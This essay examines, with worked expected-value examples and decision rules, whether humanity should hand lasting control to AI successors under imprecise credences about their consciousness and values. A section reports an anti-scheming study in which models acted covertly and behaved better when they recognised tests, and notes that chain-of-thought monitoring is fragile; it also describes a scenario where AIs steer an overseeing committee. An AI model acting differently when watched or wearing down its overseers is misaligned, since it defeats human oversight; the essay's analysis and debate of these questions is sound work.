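# Imprecise credences about AI successors and the choice between handover and refusal

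## The handover choice and probabilities given as ranges

In debates about the long-run future of AI, handover means giving AI systems lasting control over the decisions that shape that future, such as how societies govern themselves, which minds come into existence, and what happens to the resources of space. Some writers call it "handoff" or "succession". Refusal means that humans keep that control, however much AI helps them. Many people picture handover as a catastrophe, but a small number of philosophers, researchers and technologists think that, under the right conditions, it would be the best use of humanity's power.

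Here, an AI successor is worthy if it is conscious and has good values, and unworthy otherwise. The term "worthy successor" comes from Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who hosts interviews and symposia on the subject. He uses it more broadly, for any intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it direct the future in their place.

Nobody can currently defend a single number for the probability that an AI successor would be worthy. A range is easier to defend, but a wide range can include some probabilities at which handover is the better choice and others at which refusal is. It is then unclear what someone who holds that range should do.

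### The case for handover

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues in detail that humanity should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that do careful moral philosophy and revise their values as they learn. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a writer on ethics and former visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

His main argument compares humans and AIs as decision-makers. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, and they have each virtue only to a limited degree. Developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, so he sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could become. He also expects AIs to be far better at hard practical questions, such as how to divide up space without a race that wastes most of it, or how to stop a small group from threatening an entire civilisation.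 Some of these decisions may also have to be made faster than any human can make them.

Adelstein prefers handing over to AIs that philosophise rather than to AIs that simply preserve present human values, because past societies made terrible moral mistakes and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. Some of the open questions are also very hard. Totalism holds that the welfare value of a population depends only on its total welfare, while critical-level views hold that an extra happy life makes things better only if its welfare exceeds some set level. The best possible future for a totalist might consist of vast numbers of lives just barely worth living, and a critical-level theorist could regard that future as actively bad. If there is a right answer, he thinks, a civilisation that misses it loses nearly all the value it could have had. If there are no moral facts,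 he wants the AIs to act on a compromise among the views that people would reach after ideal reflection.

Humans could instead stay in charge and take AI advice, but Adelstein expects them to ignore it where it matters, much as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to a novice's veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The analogy is limited because moral philosophy, unlike chess, has no result that everyone can check. Forethought's summary of Fin Moorhouse's interview with Adelstein lists among its topics whether people could recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy, and why smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values. Adelstein's argument therefore gives a reason to hand over to good AIs, but it leaves open how anyone would know that a particular AI is good.

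Adelstein accepts this, and sets six conditions that AIs should meet before humans hand over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from consistently good behaviour when they had important chances to misbehave or from research that reads their motives off their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find the moral truth, sometimes hold moral views that people do not, and change their minds when the evidence changes. Professional philosophers could help to judge this.
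- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values and do not try to fix whatever they happen to value now.
- Coherence: their preferences stay fairly stable and shift only for good reasons. He thinks that current models fail here.
- Intelligence: they are up to the decisions in question, which for most decisions means that they are immensely more capable than humans.
- Testing: they have a record of good lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and there has been a period in which humans made the high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

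He doesn't expect a single formal handover. He and Moorhouse discussed political forms it could take, including elected AI representatives, political rights for digital minds, and a slow drift in which humans lose their role without deciding to. He thinks even a slow process would involve some deliberate steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system.

Consciousness is not among the six conditions, but it matters to his case because he expects digital minds to vastly outnumber humans and worries that humans in control would neglect their interests. Others make consciousness the test for handover. *Martin Rees*, Faggella's interview with the British cosmologist on The Trajectory, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". The wording may be the podcast's own, but the episode description also attributes to Rees the view that humanity is a stepping stone, and that the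 real tragedy would be to squander the chance of a far more diverse future.

Some well-known technologists ask for less. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Turing Award winner Richard Sutton likens AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off. Neither remark, as reported, sets out a test that the successor would have to pass. Adelstein's version is more useful to examine because it specifies what would have to be true for handover to be a good idea.

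### The case for refusal

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues for human control in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* (2025). He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, using measures that include hard caps on computing power and strict liability for developers. He recommends "Tool AI" instead, which can be very powerful but which people can still control. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what humans want, because power would still concentrate and states would still race one another. In his view, the future would belong to superhuman AI whether it treated people well or badly.

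Aguirre allows that humanity may eventually choose to build more sovereign systems, something like wise benefactors, once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely, so his refusal is not permanent. He regards that decision as irreversible and wants humanity as a whole to make it. He and Adelstein therefore disagree less about the eventual outcome than one might expect. Aguirre would ask for more evidence, and no evidence about the AI would settle his concern about who decides.

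Other opponents reject the end goal of AI succession too. At a symposium on worthy successors, described in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the former member of Congress Brad Carson said that AI could remain just a tool, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. *Why I am not a successionist* goes further, with a thought experiment in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay distinguishes this from the evolution of humans out of apes, and prefers a future for our actual descendants even if it contains less value by some objective count. It makes an exception where human extinction is nearly inevitable anyway.

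A higher probability of worthiness would change little for someone with that view. It might change something for Aguirre, and for Adelstein the choice depends almost entirely on that probability.

### Trust and decisions

"Handover" can mean two things, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguished in March 2026. Handing over trust means letting AI systems into a position from which they could do you serious harm if they chose to. Handing over decisions means letting them decide, either openly or because the human who signs off approves whatever they recommend.

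People can hand over trust or decisions on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of her code has handed over some trust, since it could plant a security hole that she would never notice. If she also stops choosing how the program fits together and accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously unreasonable, she has handed over decisions too. For a large-scale case, Kokotajlo uses an example from *AI 2027* in which a human committee keeps the formal right to overrule a group of superintelligent AIs. The AIs negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object because the AIs met every earlier objection by patiently explaining why it was wrong.

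The two also call for different evidence. Kokotajlo imagines a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate might be honest, obey every instruction and leave quietly when dismissed, and still be the wrong choice because her aims or her appetite for risk differ from the board's. Similarly, tests showing that an AI does not deceive its operators are evidence about whether to trust it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether its long-term goals are good, which is what matters when it makes the decisions.

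The line between handing over decisions and handing over trust isn't sharp. A president might make every decision himself but rely on briefings that an AI wrote. And the employees of any company could wreck it if they all agreed to, yet few people would say the shareholders had handed it over. Still, the distinction clarifies the choice between handover and refusal, which is about whether to hand over a civilisation's decisions permanently. Doing that also means handing over trust, because humans who could take back control whenever they liked would not have given it away for good. But a society that depended on AIs able to overthrow it could hand over a great deal of trust, and run a serious risk, without choosing handover, as long as it still made its own large decisions.

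Adelstein would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If humans could actually use that process, the arrangement would look more like a long delegation than a lasting handover.

### Credences, precise and imprecise

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences guide choices through expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. On the standard view, a rational person has a single credence in each claim and picks the option with the highest expected value.

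It is a lot to ask that people assign a single exact probability to every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the claim that global temperatures will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. A credence of 0.75 may be reasonable, but it is hard to see what in the evidence would favour 0.75 over 0.75001 or 0.7497.

A single probability doesn't show whether it is based on evidence or on a lack of it. For example, you might know that one coin is fair and have watched it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while a second coin has an unknown bias and you have never seen it tossed. If you must give one number for heads, you will probably say 0.5 for both. The first 0.5 is based on what you know about the coin, but the second is based only on having no reason to favour either side. You would give the same number for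 almost any other coin you knew nothing about.

Imprecise credences distinguish the two cases by representing a belief as a set or range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't single out one number. The credence in heads is exactly 0.5 for the fair coin, and for the unknown coin it can be the whole interval from 0 to 1. More formally, a person's beliefs correspond to a credal set, which is a set of probability functions that each assign consistent probabilities to all the claims in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which every member has a precise opinion and only the committee as a whole represents what the person believes. In the version Vallinder examines in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, the set includes every function that is in some sense compatible with the evidence.

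An imprecise credence of 0 to 1 does not mean that every bias of the coin is equally likely. Someone who believed that could average over the biases and get a precise credence of 0.5. Nor does an imprecise credence have to mean that the person is confused about her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary.

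The difference can affect what people choose. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences if people maximise expected value, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set describes the urn more naturally, with a probability of one third for red and a range from zero to two thirds for blue. People with both preferences seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they don't know. This doesn't prove that they should, and some experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than researchers usually assume.

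### The base case

The probability that an AI successor would be worthy looks much more like the unknown coin than the fair one. The consequences are easier to follow with a simple numerical example, called the base case. Its numbers are all illustrative, not estimates.

A successor is worthy if it is conscious and has good values, so the probability p that it is worthy is the credence that it is conscious multiplied by the credence that its values are good given that it is conscious. If the first credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second from 0.5 to 0.89, then p ranges from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.801, or about 0.1 to 0.8.

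The words "given that it is conscious" remove one source of imprecision. Suppose someone instead had a credence of 0.6 that the successor is conscious and a separate credence of 0.7 that its values are good, with no view about how the two are connected. The probability of both can't exceed 0.6, the smaller number, and it can't be below 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3, because two claims that are each this probable have to overlap. So two precise credences would leave a range from 0.3 to 0.6.

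The base case also allows any credence in the first range to go with any credence in the second. A person might instead think that a higher credence in consciousness should go with a lower credence in good values, perhaps because a conscious AI would have interests that compete with ours. If the credence in good values fell steadily from 0.89 to 0.5 as the credence in consciousness rose from 0.2 to 0.9, p would run only from about 0.18 to 0.45, a narrower range than in the base case.

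Now the values. Handover is worth 100 if the successor is worthy and 0 if it is not. Refusal is worth 40 either way.

| Option | Successor worthy (probability p) | Successor unworthy (probability 1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | 100 | 0 | 100p, from 10 to 80 |
| Refusal | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Handover and refusal have equal expected value when 100p = 40, which gives a threshold of p = 0.4. Refusal's is higher below the threshold, and handover's is higher above it. Refusal is ahead by 30 at the bottom of the range, and handover is ahead by 40 at the top.

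These values are much simplified, and the threshold is sensitive to them. In general, it equals the value of refusal minus the value of an unworthy successor, divided by the value of a worthy successor minus the value of an unworthy one. The 0 for an unworthy successor covers very different futures, from a hostile AI that fills the world with suffering to an AI that feels nothing but governs a happy human population competently, which many people would count as a decent outcome. The threshold would rise to 0.7 if unworthy successors were worth −100 on average, and fall to 0.25 if they were worth 20.

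The value of 40 for refusal is just as open to dispute. Adelstein would put it far lower, and his worry about neglected digital minds suggests that it should differ between the two columns, since human control would go worst if AIs can suffer. Aguirre would presumably put it higher, because he expects controllable tools to transform medicine and science.

Handover's expected value ranges from 10 to 80, while refusal's is fixed at 40. The midpoint of the probability range is 0.45, slightly above the threshold of 0.4, and more of the range lies above the threshold than below it. Neither fact is a reason to choose handover without a further judgement about how probable the different parts of the range are. Someone who adds that judgement and averages has gone back to a single probability. If she counts every value of p equally, that probability is 0.45, and handover has the higher expected value,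 45 against 40.

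## Whether these credences should be imprecise

The base case used wide ranges for the credence that an AI successor would be conscious and the credence that a conscious successor would have good values. Researchers have some evidence on both questions, and they have started to turn the evidence on consciousness into probabilities. Those probabilities depend heavily on choices that the evidence doesn't settle. This is the usual reason for preferring a range to a single number, though some philosophers think it is a bad one.

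### Evidence about consciousness

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that various systems have subjective experience. Its model includes 13 "stances" on consciousness rather than a single theory. Some are scientific theories and others are looser outlooks. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to many specialised processes, while the "biological analogy" stance is based on broad similarities to living organisms.

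The model starts from 206 indicators, such as whether a system is carbon-based or how well it solves unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each indicator. The indicators are evidence for more general features, such as attention or self-modelling, and each stance specifies how strongly each feature bears on consciousness. That strength depends on how much more common the feature is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones, and on how rare it is in unconscious ones. Finding a feature that scores at the top of both scales multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45, while finding one with a moderate score on both multiplies them by about 2.4.

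The model starts each stance with the same prior probability of consciousness, one in six, and updates it using the indicators. It then averages the 13 results, giving more weight to stances that a panel of consciousness experts found more plausible.

| System | Weighted median probability | Range of medians across stances |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.6 to 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.82 |
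| Language models from 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.006 | at most 0.03 |

The figure for humans is as low as 0.85 because the model leaves out the evidence people have from their own experience. It uses only the indicators, as if humans were a newly discovered species. The result for ELIZA is a useful check because it shows that being able to hold a conversation isn't enough for a high score.

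The estimate of 0.08 for language models is much less reliable than it looks. It averages over stances that disagree sharply, from 0.02 on the biological analogy to 0.57 on a stance based on cognitive complexity, and it depends on the prior. Overall, the indicators were about 0.43 times as probable if the language models were conscious as if they were not, so they multiply the odds of consciousness by 0.43. This turns prior odds of 1 to 5 into a probability of about 0.08. If the same multiplier applied to every prior, a prior of 0.5 would become about 0.3, and a prior of 0.9 would become about 0.8. This shortcut is rough, because averaging across stances is not itself a Bayesian update, but for humans it gives 0.97 from a prior of 0.5, close to the model's 0.95.

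Shiller and colleagues say it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose the prior partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they tentatively endorse only the comparisons: the evidence counts against consciousness in these language models, but much less strongly than it does for ELIZA. The survey data are also thin. Sixteen experts answered at least some questions about language models, only two answered for chickens, and the team itself supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA.

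*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses a second framework, which sorts theories by what they take consciousness to depend on: outward behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the way an organism maintains itself, or its interaction with an environment. Its illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious vary even more widely, from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Much of the difference comes from how someone divides their credence among the five levels. The two projects share an author, and the later one reuses the earlier one's ratings of evidence, so they are not independent. Chandaria and colleagues warn that their spread shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not an empirically established range, so nobody should simply adopt 0.01 to 0.8 as a credal set.

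Neither project assesses the kind of AI anyone would consider as a successor. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that many indicators of consciousness overlap with the features that general intelligence needs, in which case more capable systems may become stronger candidates for consciousness on some theories. On other theories, greater capability would make no difference. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, and greater intelligence doesn't bring a machine closer to being alive. So the gap between theories could be wider for a successor than for today's systems.

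### Asking about valence instead

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, thinks better measurements won't help much, because science has no good way to explain why anything is conscious. He proposes asking about valence, which is whether a state is good (like joy) or bad (like pain) for the one in it. He assumes that a being matters morally only if it is sentient, meaning it has conscious experiences with valence.

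Sentience therefore requires both consciousness and states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious, and researchers can investigate the second without settling the first. McClelland compares this to colour vision in sharks. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can know they don't experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, an AI with no states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious isn't sentient, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland argues that the test doesn't depend on whether unfelt pain counts as pain, because researchers only need to check whether a state would have valence if it were conscious.

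It is still hard to tell whether an AI has such states. A language model might have learned from human writing to talk as if it had preferences, or be playing a character who has them. Human emotions also involve the body, and it is unclear what that means for a system without one. But McClelland thinks these are ordinary scientific difficulties that research can reduce.

He advises against building AIs with valenced states. He doesn't discuss handover, but a test for valence could rule out a successor, while it would do little to show that one is worthy. Suppose a worthy successor must be sentient and have good values. If researchers became 90% confident that a successor would lack valence even if it were conscious, the base case's range of 0.1 to 0.8 would shrink to 0.01 to 0.08, and refusal would have the higher expected value throughout that range. If they became 95% confident that it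 would have valence, the range would be 0.095 to 0.76, almost as wide as before.

It also isn't obvious that sentience should matter this much. A successor could be conscious without ever feeling good or bad. It would count as worthy in the base case if its values were good, although McClelland would say it had no welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that an AI's life can go well or badly for it even if it isn't conscious. They discuss AI agents with written memories and goals, including one in a simulated town that invited every resident to a Valentine's Day party and adjusted its plans to their suggestions. They argue that, on many theories, such an agent has desires and getting what it desires is good for it.

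Someone convinced by this might drop consciousness from the definition of a worthy successor, so that p would be the credence that its values are good. If that credence also ranged from 0.5 to 0.89 for unconscious successors, the whole range would exceed the threshold of 0.4, and handover would be the better choice. Some of the apparent uncertainty about what to do is therefore uncertainty about what makes a successor worth having, which no test of the AI can resolve.

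### Evidence about values

Developers can at least observe how their models behave. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which describes an attempt to stop models from secretly breaking rules. They taught two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. In tests designed to tempt one of them, o3, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from about 13% to about 0.4%.

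But the trained models also recognised more often that someone was testing them. The researchers found that models behave better when they recognise a test, so this may explain some of the improvement. They could investigate this only because the models wrote out their reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including staff at several leading AI companies, had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this kind of monitoring is fragile, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it and future training methods could make its reasoning unreadable.

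Passing a test can be only weak evidence that an AI has good values. Suppose an AI with good values would pass 99% of the time, and an AI with bad values that usually recognises tests would pass 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of good values by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, which raises a credence of 0.5 to only about 0.52. Many passes would add up to strong evidence if each test were a separate chance to detect bad values, but not if the AI passes them all for the same reason.

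A far more capable successor would be better at recognising tests and would have options that no current model has, so good behaviour by a coding assistant is weak evidence about what a system would do once nobody could stop it. Chandaria and colleagues argue that evidence about consciousness calibrated on humans doesn't automatically carry over to systems built very differently, and the same is true of evidence about values. Current tests also mostly measure honesty and obedience, and an AI could have both and still have the wrong aims, like Kokotajlo's candidate for chief executive. If a successor kept revising its values, as Adelstein wants, developers would also need evidence about where the revisions would lead.

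For these reasons, we can't simply use the observed rate of good behaviour in present models as our credence that a successor's values would be good, though none of this shows that those values would be bad.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and imprecision

Experts can disagree widely while each holds a precise credence, so their disagreement doesn't show that the credence must be imprecise. When Shiller and colleagues asked 13 experts to rate the plausibility of the biological analogy from 0 to 10, two answered 0 and three answered 9. An outsider who trusts them all equally can use the average, 5.5. Averaging equally may be unwise if some experts are much better informed than others, but she can change the weights and still get a single number.

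A person can also be unsure which precise credence is right. Suppose she thinks the evidence supports a single probability of worthiness, but is 50% confident that it is 0.2 and 50% confident that it is 0.7. For the purpose of choosing, her credence is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. This exceeds the base case's threshold, so she should choose handover.

The Digital Consciousness Model represents this kind of uncertainty with distributions for its priors. One prior with an average of 0.5 might be spread over most of the possible values, while another is concentrated near 0.5. The first usually changes more when new evidence arrives, but until then both imply a probability of exactly 0.5, so even a wide distribution gives a precise credence.

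A person with an imprecise credence has no weights for averaging 0.2 and 0.7, so ordinary expected value gives her a range of answers. If that range includes the threshold, she needs a new decision rule. A person who merely disagrees with others, or is unsure which number is right, can keep using ordinary expected value.

It matters whether imprecise credences are ever reasonable, because if everyone ought to have precise ones, choosing between handover and refusal is a problem of ordinary risk, however hard the probabilities are to estimate.

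### The case for imprecise credences

The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise credences in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) and *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). He thinks a credence should reflect how specific the evidence is as well as which hypotheses it favors. When the evidence is vague or incomplete, a precise credence is more precise than the evidence justifies.

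An exact credence commits a person to very fine comparisons. Imagine an urn with 1,000 balls, some of them red. Someone whose credence in a worthy successor is exactly 0.45 must think a worthy successor is more probable than drawing a red ball if 449 of the balls are red, and less probable if 451 are. Nothing anyone knows about AI supports a comparison that fine. Someone with an imprecise credence of 0.1 to 0.8 can still think a worthy successor is more probable than drawing a red ball if 50 are red, and less probable if 900 are. She makes no comparison if between 100 and 800 are red.

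Precise credences can also lead to confident predictions from almost no information. Suppose you toss 1,000 coins, each from a different mint you know nothing about. If your credence that each coin will land heads is exactly 0.5, and you treat the tosses as independent, you should be about 95% confident that between 469 and 531 of them will land heads. Knowing nothing about the mints does not seem to justify that confidence.

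A defender of precise credences can reply that you shouldn't treat the tosses as independent, since for all you know every mint favours heads. That avoids the silly prediction, but you then need exact credences about whether the mints share a bias and how large it is, and you have no evidence about either.

In their work on AI consciousness, Shiller and colleagues considered reserving some weight for theories that nobody has thought of yet. They decided against it because they didn't know how much weight to give such a theory or what it would imply about any particular system. Leaving it out in effect gives it a weight of zero, which nobody believes is right. They note that general outlooks like the biological analogy may cover some of the gap. Still, a credal set could include many weights for the unknown theory, instead of the single weight that a precise credence requires.

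### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that rational people have precise credences even when their evidence is poor. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga agrees that it seems absurd to have an exact credence that the next item will be toothpaste, but he thinks that imprecise credences permit people to make an obvious mistake.

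His argument uses two bets on some claim, which someone offers you one immediately after the other. You know in advance that both are coming, you care only about the money, and you learn nothing relevant between them. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the bets look like this:

| | Claim true | Claim false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose 10 | win 15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | win 15 | lose 10 | 25p − 10 |
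| Both bets | win 5 | win 5 | 5 |

Taking both bets gives you 5 for certain, so it would be foolish to reject both. A person with a precise credence p never will, because bet A has a positive expected value whenever p is below 0.6, and bet B whenever p is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking.

Now suppose that p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A runs from 12.5 down to −5, and that of bet B from −7.5 up to 10. A permissive rule allows you to reject A, because some probabilities in your range make it a bad bet. It then allows you to reject B for the same reason. If you reject both, you turn down a certain gain of 5, although the rule allowed each choice.

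Elga thinks it is hard to justify the natural response, which is to add a rule that someone who has rejected A must accept B. Once you have rejected A, your beliefs about the claim and the money you stand to win or lose on B are the same as if nobody had offered you A. He sees no reason why rationality should then require you to take a bet that it would otherwise let you refuse.

One reply is that you should choose a plan for both bets before the first offer and stick to it. No sensible plan includes rejecting both, because that is worse than accepting both whatever happens. Elga would ask why the plan still matters once bet A is gone. The answer has to be that people are sometimes right to treat their past choices as commitments, which is a substantive but not strange view about rationality.

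Sarah Moss replies differently in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015). She thinks someone with imprecise credences may act on one of the probabilities in her set, then change her mind and act on another, much as people can in a moral dilemma. People with precise credences can lose money this way too. If your credence fell from 0.7 to 0.3 between the offers, you would reject A and then B, and we might not call either choice irrational. But you would have changed your opinion about the claim, and the person in Elga's example hasn't changed hers, so rejecting both offers still looks worse in her case.

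Elga's bets show that anyone with imprecise credences needs some way to coordinate her choices over time, but they don't provide the missing evidence about AI consciousness. They also apply less directly to a permanent handover, which happens once, than to the smaller decisions around it. For example, a government might reject an investment that pays off only if AI successors turn out to be worthy, and then reject an insurance policy that pays out only if they don't, even though buying both would have left it better off for certain. If it knew both offers were coming, it would have good reason to consider them together.

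### Where the range should end

Another objection is that a range is as arbitrary as a single number, and that it has two limits to justify instead of one. If nothing in the evidence favours 0.45 over 0.46, it is hard to see what favours a lower limit of 0.1 over 0.11, or an upper limit of 0.8 over 0.79.

You could avoid setting arbitrary limits on an imprecise credence by including every probability that the evidence doesn't exclude. For AI successors, that might be nearly everything from 0 to 1, and some sets that wide never narrow, however much evidence you get. This problem is called belief inertia, and it is worse than having arbitrary limits.

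A better reply is that the exact limits are a simplification. Nobody thinks 0.1 is a reasonable credence and 0.099 is not, just as nobody thinks a person becomes tall at some exact height. The exact limits matter only if a decision depends on them. In the base case, the lower limit could rise from 0.1 to 0.35 and the upper limit fall from 0.8 to 0.45, and the range would still include the threshold of 0.4. However, some decision rules use only the lowest expected value in the range, and for those the exact lower limit can matter a great deal.

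Precise credences can be defended in the same way. A person can say that her 0.45 is a rough figure, and that she would make the same choice at any credence above 0.4. This defence works well if the evidence clearly favours one side of the threshold, but badly in the base case, where 0.35 is as easy to defend as 0.45. Refusal is worth 40 at either credence, while handover is worth 45 at the higher one and 35 at the lower. If the credence in good values given consciousness is 0.7, the overall credences of 0.45 and 0.35 require a credence in consciousness of about 0.64 and 0.5 respectively. Different views about the prior, or about which theories of consciousness are plausible, could easily produce a gap of that size.

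If the right credence is close to the threshold of 0.4, the two options are almost equally good, and picking the wrong one loses only about 5 in expected value. Someone who likes precise credences might therefore not be worried. But if the evidence is equally compatible with 0.1, handover could fall short of refusal by 30, and the calculation at 0.45 doesn't show this possible loss. Its definite answer may depend mostly on a number the chooser had to make up.

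### Higher stakes and wider ranges

Brian Hill offers a way to choose how wide the range should be. In *Confidence and Decision* (2013) and *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2019), he proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence we should require in the beliefs we base it on. For example, you might rely on a vague memory that a restaurant is open on Mondays, but you would check the label before giving a child medicine.

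Hill represents a person's beliefs with several credal sets, each inside the next. Narrower sets represent stronger claims, which she holds with less confidence. A function that reflects her caution assigns a set to each level of stakes, and she applies her decision rule to that set. This softens the objection about arbitrary limits, because no single range has to represent everything she believes.

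Hill wrote about decisions in general, so the numbers in this application to AI succession are invented. Suppose someone's best judgement is that p lies between 0.45 and 0.6, but she is highly confident only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.8. She must decide whether to accept a permanent handover, with the values in the base case, and whether to accept a one-year trial in which the same AI runs a city's planning department. The trial's outcomes are worth a hundredth as much: 1 if the AI is worthy, 0 if it isn't, and 0.4 if humans keep the job.

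The threshold is 0.4 in both decisions, since dividing all the values by 100 doesn't change which option is better at a given probability. A person with one precise credence would therefore make the same choice both times. Hill's method can treat them differently:

| Decision | Range for p | Expected value of using the AI | Expected value of keeping humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year trial | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
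| Permanent handover | 0.1 to 0.8 | 10 to 80 | 40 |

For the trial, she can rely on the narrower range of probabilities, which she holds with less confidence, and using the AI is the better choice on every probability in that range. The permanent handover is the more important decision, so she needs the wider range. Handover is better on some probabilities in that range and worse on others, so her beliefs don't settle the choice.

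The wide range supports refusing no more than handing over, because permanent human control would also be an enormous loss if a worthy successor would have done far better. Whether caution favours refusal depends on the rule she applies to the range, and Hill's idea is compatible with more than one rule. Hill's idea also lets her decide how cautious to be, so two people with the same evidence and values could use different ranges.

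The result of Hill's method also depends on what counts as a single decision. A society could hand over its planning departments, then its courts, then its armed forces, and judge each step with the narrow range because it looked small. Each step might seem clearly worthwhile, even though the same people would have been unable to settle the whole sequence if they had considered it at once. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed a slow drift of this kind. To use Hill's method sensibly, people would have to include in an early step's stakes any later steps it makes hard to avoid.

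## Maximality and E-admissibility

When the range for p includes the threshold, choosing the option with the highest expected value no longer gives one answer. Maximality and E-admissibility extend that rule to credal sets. Both eliminate options, so more than one can remain. If the credal set contains only one probability function, each selects whatever has the highest expected value.

### The two rules

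The statistician Peter Walley is the main advocate of maximality, which he set out in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Maximality rules out an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability function in the credal set. Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility, where the "E" stands for expectation, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). This rule keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value, or ties for the highest, under at least one probability function in the set.

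In symbols, let A be the set of options, C the credal set, and V(a, P) the expected value of option a under the probability function P. Then:

- a is maximal if (∀b ∈ A)(∃P ∈ C) V(a, P) ≥ V(b, P). For every alternative b, there is some P on which a does at least as well as b.
- a is E-admissible if (∃P ∈ C)(∀b ∈ A) V(a, P) ≥ V(b, P). There is some P on which a does at least as well as every alternative.

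The definitions differ only in the order of "for every b" and "there is some P". For a maximal option, the P that makes it at least as good as an alternative can differ from one alternative to the next, whereas for an E-admissible option a single P must make it at least as good as all of them. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, because the same P can be used for each alternative.

Both rules compare options at the same probability. Suppose a careless version of handover is worth 5 less than the ordinary version, whatever the successor is like. Its expected value ranges from 5 to 75, and ordinary handover's ranges from 10 to 80. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but the careless version is worse at every p, so both rules reject it. A cruder rule, interval dominance, would keep it. Troffaes (2007) explains in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*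 that interval dominance discards an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.

These definitions assume that the choice itself doesn't change the probabilities. The base case doesn't depend on this assumption, which could fail because a society that had decided on handover might rush the work and build a worse successor. Refusal in the base case is worth 40 whether or not the successor would be worthy, so p affects only the value of handover and can stand for the probability that the successor would be worthy if humans did hand over.

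In the base case, handover is better at p = 0.8 and refusal is better at p = 0.1. Each option is best at some probability in the range, so each is E-admissible and therefore maximal. Both rules permit either option.

The two rules always agree when there are only two options. Suppose a is maximal and b is the only alternative. By definition, a does at least as well as b on some P. Since there are no other options, a is best on that P and therefore E-admissible. With three or more options, the rules can disagree. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, proves that for any credal set with more than one member, they disagree on some set of options.

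### Deriving the threshold

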